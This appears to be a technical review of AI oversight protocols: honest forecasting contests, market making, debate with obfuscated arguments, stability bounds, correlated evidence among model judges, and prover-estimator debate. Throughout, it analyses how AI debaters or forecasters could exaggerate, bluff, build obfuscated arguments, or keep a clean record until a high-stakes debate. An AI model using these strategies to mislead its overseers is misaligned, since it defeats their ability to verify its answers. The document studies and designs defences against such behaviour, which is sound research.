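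These conditions are harder to meet in long contests, because a forecaster that is even slightly better is almost certain to win over a large number of claims. With three or more contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration. Still, Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster usually wins a long contest even when its reports are dishonest. Such a contest could help an overseer choose a model even if it doesn't provide usable probabilities.

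### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove by counting that a contest with a single prize cannot make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one claim, and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can win always, never, only if the claim is true, or only if it is false. There are infinitely many possible reports, so at least two must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster that believes one of them has the same chance of winning if it reports the other. More claims allow more combinations of winning cases, but the number is still finite, so the same argument applies.

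Their solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For a single claim and n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Each forecaster reports a probability, and the overseer waits for the outcome.
2. The overseer gives each report a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (p − y)².
3. Each forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The overseer adds 1/n times the difference between its score and the average score of the others.
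4. The overseer draws the winner using these chances, which always add up to 1.

The chance of winning is now a proper score plus a term the forecaster can't control. In the contest over B, the estimator that believes 0.8 wins with probability 0.505 if it reports 0.8 and 0.499 if it reports 0.91, so honesty is slightly better.

With several claims, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them, which is equivalent to holding the lottery on one claim picked at random. Honesty remains a dominant strategy however the claims are related. But even a perfect forecaster wins with probability at most 2/n, or 20 per cent in a field of ten. For one claim and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest that incentivizes honest reporting is better at picking the more accurate forecaster.

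A second mechanism, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each claim and gives the prize to the forecaster that wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has a better chance in every lottery, so if the claims are independent, its chance of winning the prize approaches 1 as the number of claims grows.

I-ELF may need many claims to pick a good forecaster. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) prove an upper bound on the number in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. Suppose an overseer is choosing among ten models and wants a 95 per cent chance of picking one whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best model's. By their bound, I-ELF needs at most about 29,600 claims. If all ten models reported honestly, about 1,060 claims would be enough to pick such a model by total score.

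As an alternative, Frongillo and colleagues suggest a standard learning algorithm called multiplicative weights. It picks each forecaster with a probability proportional to e^(ηT), where T is the forecaster's total score and η is a small positive number. Because η is small, a single claim changes the odds only slightly, and almost in proportion to the score on that claim. Any report more than about 4η from the forecaster's belief is then strictly worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

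| How the overseer picks the winner | Reports on independent claims | Claims needed to find a near-best forecaster among n |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | May be exaggerated or hedged | Grows with log n if everyone is honest |
| ELF | Honest | No number is enough if n is above 2 |
| I-ELF | Honest | Grows with n log n |
| Multiplicative weights | Close to honest | Grows with log n |

Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies log n by 3 and n log n by 300, so the choice matters most when an overseer compares many models.

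### Linked claims in a tree

I-ELF guarantees honesty only under belief independence, which means that learning the outcome of one claim, or the rivals' reports on it, wouldn't change what a forecaster expects on any other claim. This condition is needed because winning one more lottery can change who wins the contest only when the contest is close. If a close contest is more likely when the claims are true, a forecaster should give more weight to the case where they are true when choosing what to report.

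For example, suppose 101 claims all depend on the same fact, so they are either all true or all false. A forecaster believes they are true with probability 0.8, and its only rival reports 1 for every claim. If the claims are false, the forecaster wins easily. If they are true, the lotteries are nearly even, and reports closer to 1 improve its chances. Overall, it wins with probability 0.475 if it reports 0.8 and 0.568 if it reports 0.92.

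The subclaims of one tree will usually violate the assumption. In the running example, learning that A is false lowers the probability of B from 0.8 to 0.5. An overseer could instead run the contest on one claim from each of many unrelated trees. Even this isn't quite enough if the forecasters are unsure how good their rivals are, because a rival's report on one claim then gives information about its other reports. ELF avoids the problem but often chooses the wrong winner.

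*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiplicative weights can tolerate some links between claims. The guarantee applies if each claim is strongly linked to only a small block of claims, and the claims outside the block can together barely change the claim's probability. If blocks contain up to b claims, the number of claims needed grows with b². With ten linked claims per tree and no links between trees, the overseer would need 100 times as many claims as with one claim per tree, and so ten times as many trees.

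The guarantee fails if something affects every tree at once. Frongillo and colleagues imagine events that all have probability 1/4 or all have probability 3/4, and nobody knows which. The correct forecast for each event is 1/2. But if one rival always reports 1/4 and another always reports 3/4, then over many events one of them will almost certainly beat a forecaster who reports 1/2. A judge who might be lenient with every claim or strict with every claim could have the same effect.

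### Forecasters who report in turn

Under a market scoring rule, forecasters report in turn, and each earns the difference between its report's score and the previous report's score. If each forecaster reports only once, at a fixed time, it can't affect the score of the report it replaces, so its best report is its belief. This argument fails when a forecaster can report more than once. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) focuses on the smallest such market, in which Alice reports first, then Bob, then Alice again.

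A simple claim tree can give Alice a reason to wait. Suppose this time that A and B are independent, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the market is about whether both hold. Alice knows whether A is true, and Bob knows whether B is true. Under the log score, Alice expects to earn 0.143 if she reveals what she knows in the first round. If she waits until Bob has reported, she expects to earn 0.260. Her information is worth more once Bob has revealed his because the main claim depends on both.

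According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), Chen and co-authors found in 2010 that traders can't profit from bluffing when their signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, but can when the signals are independent before it is fixed. The second case applies here, so a market whose traders specialise in different branches of a tree may be especially prone to delay and bluffing.

The scoring rule also affects when traders report. Schoenebeck and colleagues consider an event with a prior probability of 0.02, where each trader has a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. One signal hardly changes the forecast for such a rare event, but a third can change it a lot if the first two pointed the same way. Under the quadratic score, the third trader to report expects to be paid nearly four times as much as the first, so traders prefer to wait. Under the log score, the expected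 payments for the first three reports fall from 0.0162 to 0.0153 to 0.0134, so traders have no incentive to wait.

Ghoneim and Williamson give an example of how much a trader can gain by misleading others. A market opens at 0.5 under the log score. One trader believes the probability is 0.4, and another would report 0.7 without the market's influence.

| What the trader who believes 0.4 does | Expected payoff |
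|---|---|
| Reports 0.4 first | 0.020 |
| Waits for the report of 0.7, then reports 0.4 | 0.192 |
| Reports 0.51 first, waits for the other trader to report 0.8, then reports 0.4 | 0.378 |

The bluffing trader initially loses 0.004. The bluff works because the other trader adds 0.1 to whichever outcome the market favours, which a more careful trader wouldn't do. Ghoneim and Williamson remove these incentives by paying traders only for their last report and comparing it with other traders' private beliefs. However, the sponsor's largest possible loss then grows in proportion to the number of traders.

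### Oversight by market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a method of AI oversight modelled on such a market. One AI, the market maker, predicts how likely a person is to answer yes to a question once the process ends. A second AI, the trader, then gives the person an argument meant to move their opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker predicts again, and the cycle repeats until its predictions stop changing. The overseer then discards the trader and uses the market maker to answer questions.

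A stable prediction suggests that no further argument from the trader would change the person's mind. The market maker has learned to predict what the person would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. This is an honest forecast of the person's opinion, but it matches the probability that the claim is true only if the arguments lead the person to the right degree of confidence. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might be more convincing than true ones, and suggests letting the trader question earlier versions of itself to expose lies.

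Because the trader moves repeatedly, the problem of returning traders appears here too. If it cares about its total reward, it can release its information in small pieces, or argue for one side and then the other to profit from both swings. Hubinger therefore requires each AI to consider only its reward for the current step. He thinks debate needs a different condition, that an AI may plan within one debate but not across several, and he expects that condition to be harder to verify.

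According to one reply to the proposal, debate can handle larger arguments than market making can. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants to know the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to a single addition in about ten steps. In market making, the person has to be convinced of the whole sum, which takes about a thousand additions. The person could save time by accepting the market maker's own predictions for each half of the list. But unless each prediction rests on simpler ones, two wrong answers could support each other.

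In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a version with language models. The same model played both roles, and the market maker also replaced the human judge. The process ended after ten judgments, or once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. The average change ranged from −1.0 to 2.7 points for GPT models and from −0.9 to 5.0 points for Llama models. The method was up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate.

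These results show that arguing with a model can improve its answers, but they provide little evidence about incentives. Gho and colleagues prompted the models instead of training them on the market's payoffs, and didn't test traders that set out to deceive. Some of the improvement over the first answers may come from the extra reasoning.

### Win-or-lose debates and keeping the best model

In a debate with a win-or-lose verdict, an AI gains nothing from a well-calibrated probability unless it helps to win. If two debaters state probabilities for a single disputed claim and the one with the better score wins, they are playing the contest in which a belief of 0.3 leads to a report of 0. The overseer can avoid this by rewarding each debater with the difference between their scores. (The AIs in prover-estimator debate have different roles and separate payoffs.)

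Training a model against a copy of itself makes the contestants equally skilled, but they may be too similar for the results on approximate honesty to apply. Suppose both copies believe that each of 1,000 claims has a 0.8 probability of being true, and both report 0.8. They then always tie, and each wins half the time. If one copy raises a single report to 0.81, it wins whenever that claim is true, which is 80 per cent of the time. Random variation in the copies' reports would weaken the incentive to exaggerate, because one small change would then rarely decide the contest.

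Models compete when developers train several and keep only the one with the best average proper score, but not when developers train a single model to maximise that score. Keeping only the best scorer can favour overconfidence even if none of the models is strategic. Suppose 20 independent claims each have probability 0.5. One model correctly reports 0.5 for all of them, while ten others report 0.4 or 0.6 at random for each claim. The correct model has the best score less than 6 per cent of the time, because at least one of the others usually guesses well. With 1,000 claims, it has the best score more than 99 per cent of the time.

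Testing on many independent claims can therefore prevent lucky models from winning, but a strategic model with a large lead can still hedge. If the developer needs honest probabilities as well as a good model, multiplicative weights are a compromise. The developer would sometimes keep a slightly worse model, but no model could gain much by reporting probabilities far from its beliefs.

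## How errors in subclaims change the main claim

An AI can report honestly on every subclaim and still leave the overseer with little idea whether the main claim is true. For example, if exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is zero. A debater who wants to defend a false claim can break it into subclaims this way on purpose.

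### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano had already fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, they replaced a reward for winning, which encouraged debaters to exaggerate their probabilities, with a proper scoring rule.

"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" reports no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. If the judge checks a random step, that step will be correct every time in the correct argument and almost every time in the flawed one.

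In the simplest version of the trick, which comes from logic, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a claim X that both sides think is equally likely to be true or false, then arguing for "X" and for "if X, then F". Exactly one of these subclaims is false. If X is true, the false one is "if X, then F". Otherwise it is "X" (in logic, "if X, then F" counts as true when X is false). The debater can split each subclaim again in a similar way. After ten levels, one of the 1,024 final subclaims is false.

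Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from number theory. A quick test can show that a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. But if the number is the product of two large random primes, no known method finds those factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into intervals and assert that each interval contains none. Both debaters can run the test and learn that some assertion is false. To identify which one, the honest debater would have to narrow down where a factor lies, and doing that repeatedly would factor the number.

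Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. They were more worried by the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. In two honest trees, about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a leaf claim to side with the honest debater.

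According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, recursion saves no work when arguments are obfuscated, because the honest debater has to check every step. One possible remedy is for the second debater to set similar problems with answers it has secretly planted. In the prime number debate, it could multiply two primes of its own and ask the first debater which interval contains a factor. A debater who can't answer has no basis for its assertions about the original number. This approach works for only some kinds of problem.

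Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it were its conclusion wrong. Either the argument must be small, or its conclusion must stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Stability

The stability condition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes the second possibility precise. Let f be the aggregator, z the correct answers to the subclaims, and z′ a set of answers that may contain random errors. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

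P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(f(z′) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε.

The errors can be related in any way, so the bound has to hold for the most damaging pattern.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a research agent that defends a statistical assumption by appealing to the literature. The assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it. Suppose 66 of 99 papers do. The majority changes only if at least 17 of those 66 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong ones is 66ε, so the probability that at least 17 are wrong is at most 66ε/17 ≈ 3.9ε. If two-thirds of a very large number of papers support the assumption, this bound approaches 4ε.

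| Aggregator and correct answers | Errors needed to change the result | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong result if each subclaim is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | 17 | About 4 | About 4% |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| AND of 99, all true | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The last two rows reach their maximum when no two errors ever occur together, which is how an obfuscated argument works.

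Sensitivity also depends on the answers. If exactly one subclaim of an AND is false, the parent is false, and only an error in that subclaim's answer could make it true, so ρ is 1. A judge can therefore confirm with one check that an AND is false, but may have to check every subclaim to confirm that it is true.

### Choosing what to check

Fractional block sensitivity, a measure from query complexity, gives ρ for any aggregator. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing the answers to all of them changes the parent's answer. Each sensitive block H gets a weight w(H) ≥ 0, and the weights of the blocks containing any given subclaim must sum to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks.

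A linear program finds this maximum. If an opponent corrupts each block H with probability ε·w(H), every subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the parent is wrong with probability ε times the total weight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that the maximum is therefore the smallest ρ for which the split is stable.

This linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and minimizes the sum t₁ + … + t_q, subject to the weights in each sensitive block adding up to at least 1. If a checker uses the optimal weights and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/(t₁ + … + t_q), it picks a member of any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

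For example, suppose a patch is safe if the tests exercise the changed code and at least two of three sources (the documentation, a trial run and the source code) confirm what the library call does. Alice, who defends the patch, says all four subclaims are true. She could be wrong about the patch because the claim about the tests is false, or because two of the sources don't confirm what the call does. The best weights are 1 for the tests and ½ for each source, so ρ is 2.5. The checker should pick the tests 40 per cent of the time and each source 20 per cent. The checker then has a 40 per cent chance of catching either kind of error. If the checker picked all four subclaims equally often, it would have only a 25 per cent chance of catching a false claim about the tests.

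### A debate without probabilities

Li and colleagues base a debate protocol on this calculation. Alice defends an answer and Bob looks for errors, but neither states a probability. The overseer sets the aggregator, a depth d and a limit ρ in advance.

1. Alice gives her answer to the main question.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims and states whether each is true or false. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the one she is defending, she loses.
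3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at her stated answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random using the dual weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels.
5. The judge checks the leaf they have reached. Alice wins if her answer is correct.

Suppose Alice's main answer is wrong. Her false answers to the subclaims must form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would change the result from her wrong answer to the right one. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, she has lost with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, even though Bob never knew which of her answers were false.

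A tree with three levels, 99 subclaims per split and a limit of 4 has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but a wrong Alice loses at least one run in 4³ = 64. If the debaters play 64 times, the judge checks 64 leaves and catches her with a probability of at least 63 per cent. Raising this to 95 per cent takes 191 runs. If every split were a bare majority of 50 out of 99, the limit would have to be 50, and she might lose only one run in 50³ = 125,000.

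Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. If Alice knows the correct answers and a stable way to split each claim, she wins every run no matter what Bob does. If her main answer is wrong, Bob's sampling rule guarantees the same chance of catching her whatever she tries, so he almost certainly wins at least one run if they play often enough. If Bob could spot the false answer, he would do better in a single run to pick it than to sample, so the sampling rule is dominant only up to a small remaining chance of failure. Prover-estimator debate instead relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium and guarantees correct answers only on average across questions.

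Alice has only a weak incentive to be honest in any one run. She may win 63 times out of 64 even if she is dishonest, so she will lie if lying brings her an outside benefit worth more than 1/64 of a win. The overseer can strengthen the incentive by playing many runs and counting a single loss as losing overall.

That rule penalises an Alice who is honest but unsure. Suppose her main answer is right, but she is mistaken about a tenth of the 66 papers she lists as supportive. Bob picks one of her mistakes in a tenth of the runs, and she must then defend it for two more levels, so she loses at least one run in 160 on average. Over 191 runs, her chance of losing at least once is about 70 per cent or more. Even if Alice made no mistakes, a judge who wrongly rejected one correct leaf in a hundred would cause her to fail 85 per cent of the time. The overseer could allow a few losses, but would then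 need more runs to tell her apart from a liar. Asking for truth values gives the protocol its strong guarantee, but prevents Alice from expressing the doubts that probabilities were meant to capture.

### Why no protocol needs far fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given tree, no other protocol can do much better. The proof assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the judge gets a different question at each leaf. Even a checker that sees the whole tree, chooses each check based on earlier ones and gets help from an honest Bob needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ checks to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, whether the main claim is true or false. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5 per cent error rate, that is 58 checks, compared with the protocol's 191.

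The proof uses the block weights of the first linear program to define a random set of leaves whose reversal would change the main claim. Any one leaf belongs to the set with probability at most ρ⁻ᵈ, so a checker who looks at m leaves finds a member of the set with probability at most m·ρ⁻ᵈ. At least one such set must therefore be this hard to find, and a checker who looks at none of its leaves cannot tell the true version of the main claim from the false one.

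The bound assumes that a checker can learn the judge's opinion only by asking for it. Complexity theorists have stronger methods that let a single untrusted prover convince a weak verifier, but the verifier needs the full rules of the computation, and nobody can write out the rules of human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one prover can still be enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. They cite an earlier proof that no such method works for every computation that consults a judge, because without this stability the verifier must check every consultation.

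A computation that tolerates errors in 5 per cent of the judge's answers has a sensitivity of at most 20, so this condition and bounded sensitivity are closely related. Bob, too, needs only a linear program and a source of random numbers, which a short piece of software could supply. In both schemes, most of the overseer's protection comes from the structure of the argument, and much less from a second AI's ability to find mistakes.

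### Long proofs and other conjunctive arguments

Many good arguments don't have this structure. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on a forum, Barnes objected that its stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post.

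She objected to the 2025 definition, which required the parent's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition allows ρ to be greater than 1, so it permits conjunctions, but they need more runs. A proof of 1,024 steps, halved ten times, has ρ = 2 at each level and needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, so the overseer would do just as well to check every step. A few conjunctive levels are practical if the rest of the tree is robust. For example, one AND of two claims above two levels of two-thirds majorities gives a catch rate of at least 1 in 2 × 4 × 4 = 32.

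Mathematical subclaims can avoid this problem if the prover writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, where software checks each step. A proof of any length then becomes a single leaf, so errors can't accumulate. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. This works well for mathematics and for software with a precise specification, but it doesn't help with the physics debates, which often depended on how to model a situation.

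Irving replied to Barnes that an honest debater needs arguments that are compact as well as stable, and must know the answers to its subclaims. Nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Another participant, Jacob Pfau, proposed testing models on questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but was unsure what independent evidence would look like for them.

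### Evidence that fails together

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general method for achieving stability is to replace each of the judge's answers with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. They caution that asking the judge more questions can't establish that the pieces are independent. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest taking the majority answer across several phrasings of a question or across several people. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, considers the case where the pieces aren't independent, which can be worked out with elementary probability.

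Suppose each of eleven pieces of evidence is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| How the eleven pieces fail | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.03% |
| All together, because of one shared blind spot | 10% |
| Six at a time, chosen at random | 18% |

In the second row, the vote fails as often as a single piece, and adding more pieces that err in the same cases doesn't help. The overseer can't discover this by testing the pieces one at a time, because each has the same error rate in every row. The third row is the worst case, and the stability bound gives its failure rate. Changing a unanimous vote of eleven takes six errors, so ρ is 11/6, and 11/6 × 10 per cent is 18 per cent. Stability therefore limits the damage from correlated errors, but a vote is reliably better than its pieces only if their errors are largely independent.

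Weak correlations also matter. If each of k pieces is wrong with probability e, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the share that are wrong is

e(1 − e) · (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

If k pieces each have error probability e, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the share of pieces in error has variance e(1 − e)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent pieces, the variance is e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which approaches 1/r as k grows. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones and 1,000 to about 91, and the effective number never exceeds 100. The overseer would need roughly 40,000 checked claims to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero for any one pair of sources.

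The figure of a hundred effective votes describes only the variance, which doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation in one direction, an unlimited number of pieces with e = 0.1 and r = 0.01 could give the wrong majority 0.56 per cent of the time, more often than eleven independent pieces would.

Error correlations between language models are much higher than 0.01. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.206 among ten models acting as judges, so they are worth 3.51 independent judges even when unanimous. Using models from different families or varying the prompts didn't remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 votes, and no way of weighting them could recover a third vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)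 found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so better models may not solve the problem.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one of its members. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

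Contradictions can expose some shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models share to set a lower bound on their shared error, without needing correct answers. But errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradictions. To find those, an overseer has to compare the evidence with leaves that the judge has checked. The forum post proposes estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and refusing to rely on a vote if the worst-case failure rate is too high. However, a patient prover could keep its record clean until a debate that matters.

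## Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol that uses probabilities, unlike the debate between Alice and Bob. One AI, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is. If the prover's argument contains a flaw that neither AI can find, the estimator can lower its probabilities, and the prover then has to show which probability is wrong. The protocol dates from June 2025, and a corrected version of its main theorem dates from July 2026.

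### The rules

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true.
2. The estimator gives the main claim a probability p. A trusted random source draws "true" with probability p, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, which is a probability for every combination of true and false. The random source draws one combination, and the aggregator computes from it a value v for the parent claim (1 for true, 0 for false).
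5. The prover receives the round's stake times a(v − p), where a is 1 if it called p too low, −1 if it called p too high and 0 if it accepted p. The estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks a subclaim. The estimator's overall probability for that subclaim becomes the new p, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with a larger stake.
7. At a leaf, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence. The judge's verdict then replaces v, and this last round has the largest stake.

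Until the last round, the estimator's probabilities are checked only against each other. The average of v is the probability that the estimator's distribution implies for the parent claim. If this is higher than the p it gave one step earlier, its estimates are inconsistent, and a prover that claimed p was too low gains. The copy of the prover in the last step can't tailor its evidence to the path the debate took.

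### Ten subclaims and a hidden flaw

Suppose the main claim is the AND of ten leaves, so the tree has one level. The starting reward is 0.0025, the stake for the consistency check is 0.05 and the stake for the judge's verdict is 1. The prover says the main claim is true. The estimator gives it probability 0 and reports that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so every subclaim has probability 0.9. The reports are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the consistency check.

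The prover now picks a subclaim and says 0.9 is too low. If one subclaim is false and the prover doesn't know which, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its expected gain is 0. If all ten subclaims are true, it gains 0.1 every time.

The argument's sensitivity, ρ, determines the size of this gain. For an AND of ten true subclaims, ρ is 10. An estimator that gives a true main claim probability 0 is off by 1, and if its probabilities are consistent, it must be off by at least 1/10 on at least one subclaim. A prover that has the correct answers can pick the subclaim with the largest error.

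| Main claim | Prover's answer | Estimator's probabilities | Prover's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 for the main claim and each subclaim | 0.0025 |
| True | True | 0 for the main claim, 1 for each subclaim | 0.05 |
| True | True | 0 for the main claim, 0.9 for each subclaim | 0.1 |
| False, flaw can't be located | True | 0 for the main claim, 0.9 for each subclaim | 0 |
| False, flaw can't be located | False | 0 for the main claim, 0.9 for each subclaim | 0.0025 |

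The estimator loses least by conceding a true claim, and the prover does better by admitting that a false claim is false.

The stakes have to grow because the estimator can switch to a different distribution over the subclaims. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the estimator gives the main claim 0.9, then switches to the distribution in which exactly one subclaim is false. The prover has called 0.9 too low, but v is 0, so it loses 0.045 in the consistency check. It then gains 0.1 from the judge's verdict, for a net gain. If the stake for the consistency check were 0.2, the prover would lose 0.18 there and have a net loss even though it was right. With ρ = 10, the last stake must be more than ten times the one before.

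Growing stakes make the reward for an honest answer very small compared with the noise. The prover gains 0.0025 by admitting that a claim is false, but the payoff from challenging one of the subclaims has a standard deviation of 0.3. Reducing the standard error of the average payoff to 0.0025 would take 14,400 such debates.

### The estimator has no proper scoring rule

If the estimator believes a leaf is true with probability q and reports p, its expected payoff in the last round is a(p − q). This is linear in p, so the formula alone doesn't make p = q the best report. The best report depends on how the prover chooses a. The next table assumes q = 0.8 and ignores the smaller stake on the consistency check.

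| How the prover challenges | Payoff for reporting 0.5 | Payoff for reporting 0.8 | Payoff for reporting 1 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "too low" | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Picks a direction by coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Also believes 0.8, and picks the profitable direction | −0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.8 |
| Knows whether the leaf is true | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.20 | 1 |

Honesty is strictly best only in the third row, where the prover knows exactly as much as the estimator. If the prover's direction is predictable, the estimator does best with an extreme report. If the prover knows the truth, the estimator faces the same linear payment that rewarded exaggeration for a single claim, and again reports 1. An honest report still guarantees the estimator an expected loss of zero against a prover with no better information, whichever direction the prover chooses.

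The theorems therefore concern the prover's answers, not the estimator's calibration. At the equilibrium they describe, the prover is nearly always right about the main claim, so the estimator can agree with it by reporting 1 whenever it says "true" and 0 whenever it says "false". These reports score almost as well as any others could, but they give an overseer no information about which claims are doubtful.

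### Indistinguishability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't need the estimator's probabilities to match its beliefs. They need the prover to be unable to profit from them. Their condition is a version of outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and others introduced in 2021. Write x for a random question with its subclaims, h(x) for the estimator's distribution, z for a draw from that distribution and z* for the correct answers. The distribution is indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if

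|E[f(x, z*, h(x))] − E[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ

for every test f that the prover has the resources to run. A test looks at the question, a set of answers and the estimator's distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1.

A challenge is one such test. Let f return the truth value of the subclaim the prover would pick, multiplied by the prover's direction a. The difference between the two averages is then a times the gap between how often the subclaim is true and the probability the estimator gave it. This is the prover's average profit per unit of stake, so indistinguishability keeps it below δ.

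In code review, for instance, suppose 90 per cent of functions are correct. If the prover can't tell good functions from bad ones, the estimator can report 0.9 for all of them. But suppose the prover can see that a third of the functions are long, and that 76 per cent of the long ones are correct and 97 per cent of the short ones. The prover can then say 0.9 is too high for long functions and expect to gain 0.14 each time. To prevent this, the estimator has to report 0.76 for long functions and 0.97 for short ones.

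A report of 0.9 therefore means roughly that nine in ten claims of this kind are true, where a kind is a group of claims that the prover can tell apart from others. This may differ from the probability the estimator itself would assign. If the estimator can identify the seventh of ten subclaims as false but the prover can't, the estimator can report 0.9 for each without penalty and has no incentive to reveal the flaw.

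The condition also holds only on average over questions. An error of 0.5 on one question in a hundred changes the average of such a test by 0.005, so the condition can hold despite large errors on rare questions. A small δ would therefore give little protection to an overseer concerned about a rare but catastrophic bug.

### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If the prover can answer every subclaim in a stable tree, it can expect nearly the whole starting reward against any estimator, however much computing power the estimator has. To do this, the prover answers correctly, points out every error larger than ε and its direction, and always picks the subclaim with the largest error. Eventually the estimator either switches to the truth and contradicts itself, or faces the judge. The prover then gains more than everything it could have lost before.

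Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff at or below the starting reward times the share of main questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. This is because indistinguishability makes the random draw in step 2 match the prover's answers about as often as the truth does, and holds the expected profit from every later challenge close to zero.

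Soundness doesn't require stability. A prover with a false claim doesn't gain from presenting a delicate argument, though a prover with a true claim may fail to win if its only argument is delicate. According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. The exception is when developers make an argument stable by taking votes over many pieces of evidence. The guarantee then applies to the result of the votes, which can be wrong if the pieces fail together.

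Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two results to prove that if nearly all questions have stable trees that the prover can answer, then in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover, its main answer is correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. If ε is 0.01, this bound is 95 per cent. An honest prover can then secure about 99 per cent of the starting reward, while one that is wrong on a fifth of the questions can't get much more than 80 per cent, so it would do better to switch to honesty.

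The approximation has to be very close, however. The players' possible gains from deviating must be small compared with ε times the starting reward, which is 0.000025 with the stakes in the worked example. By comparison, a player can win or lose almost 1 on a single challenge.

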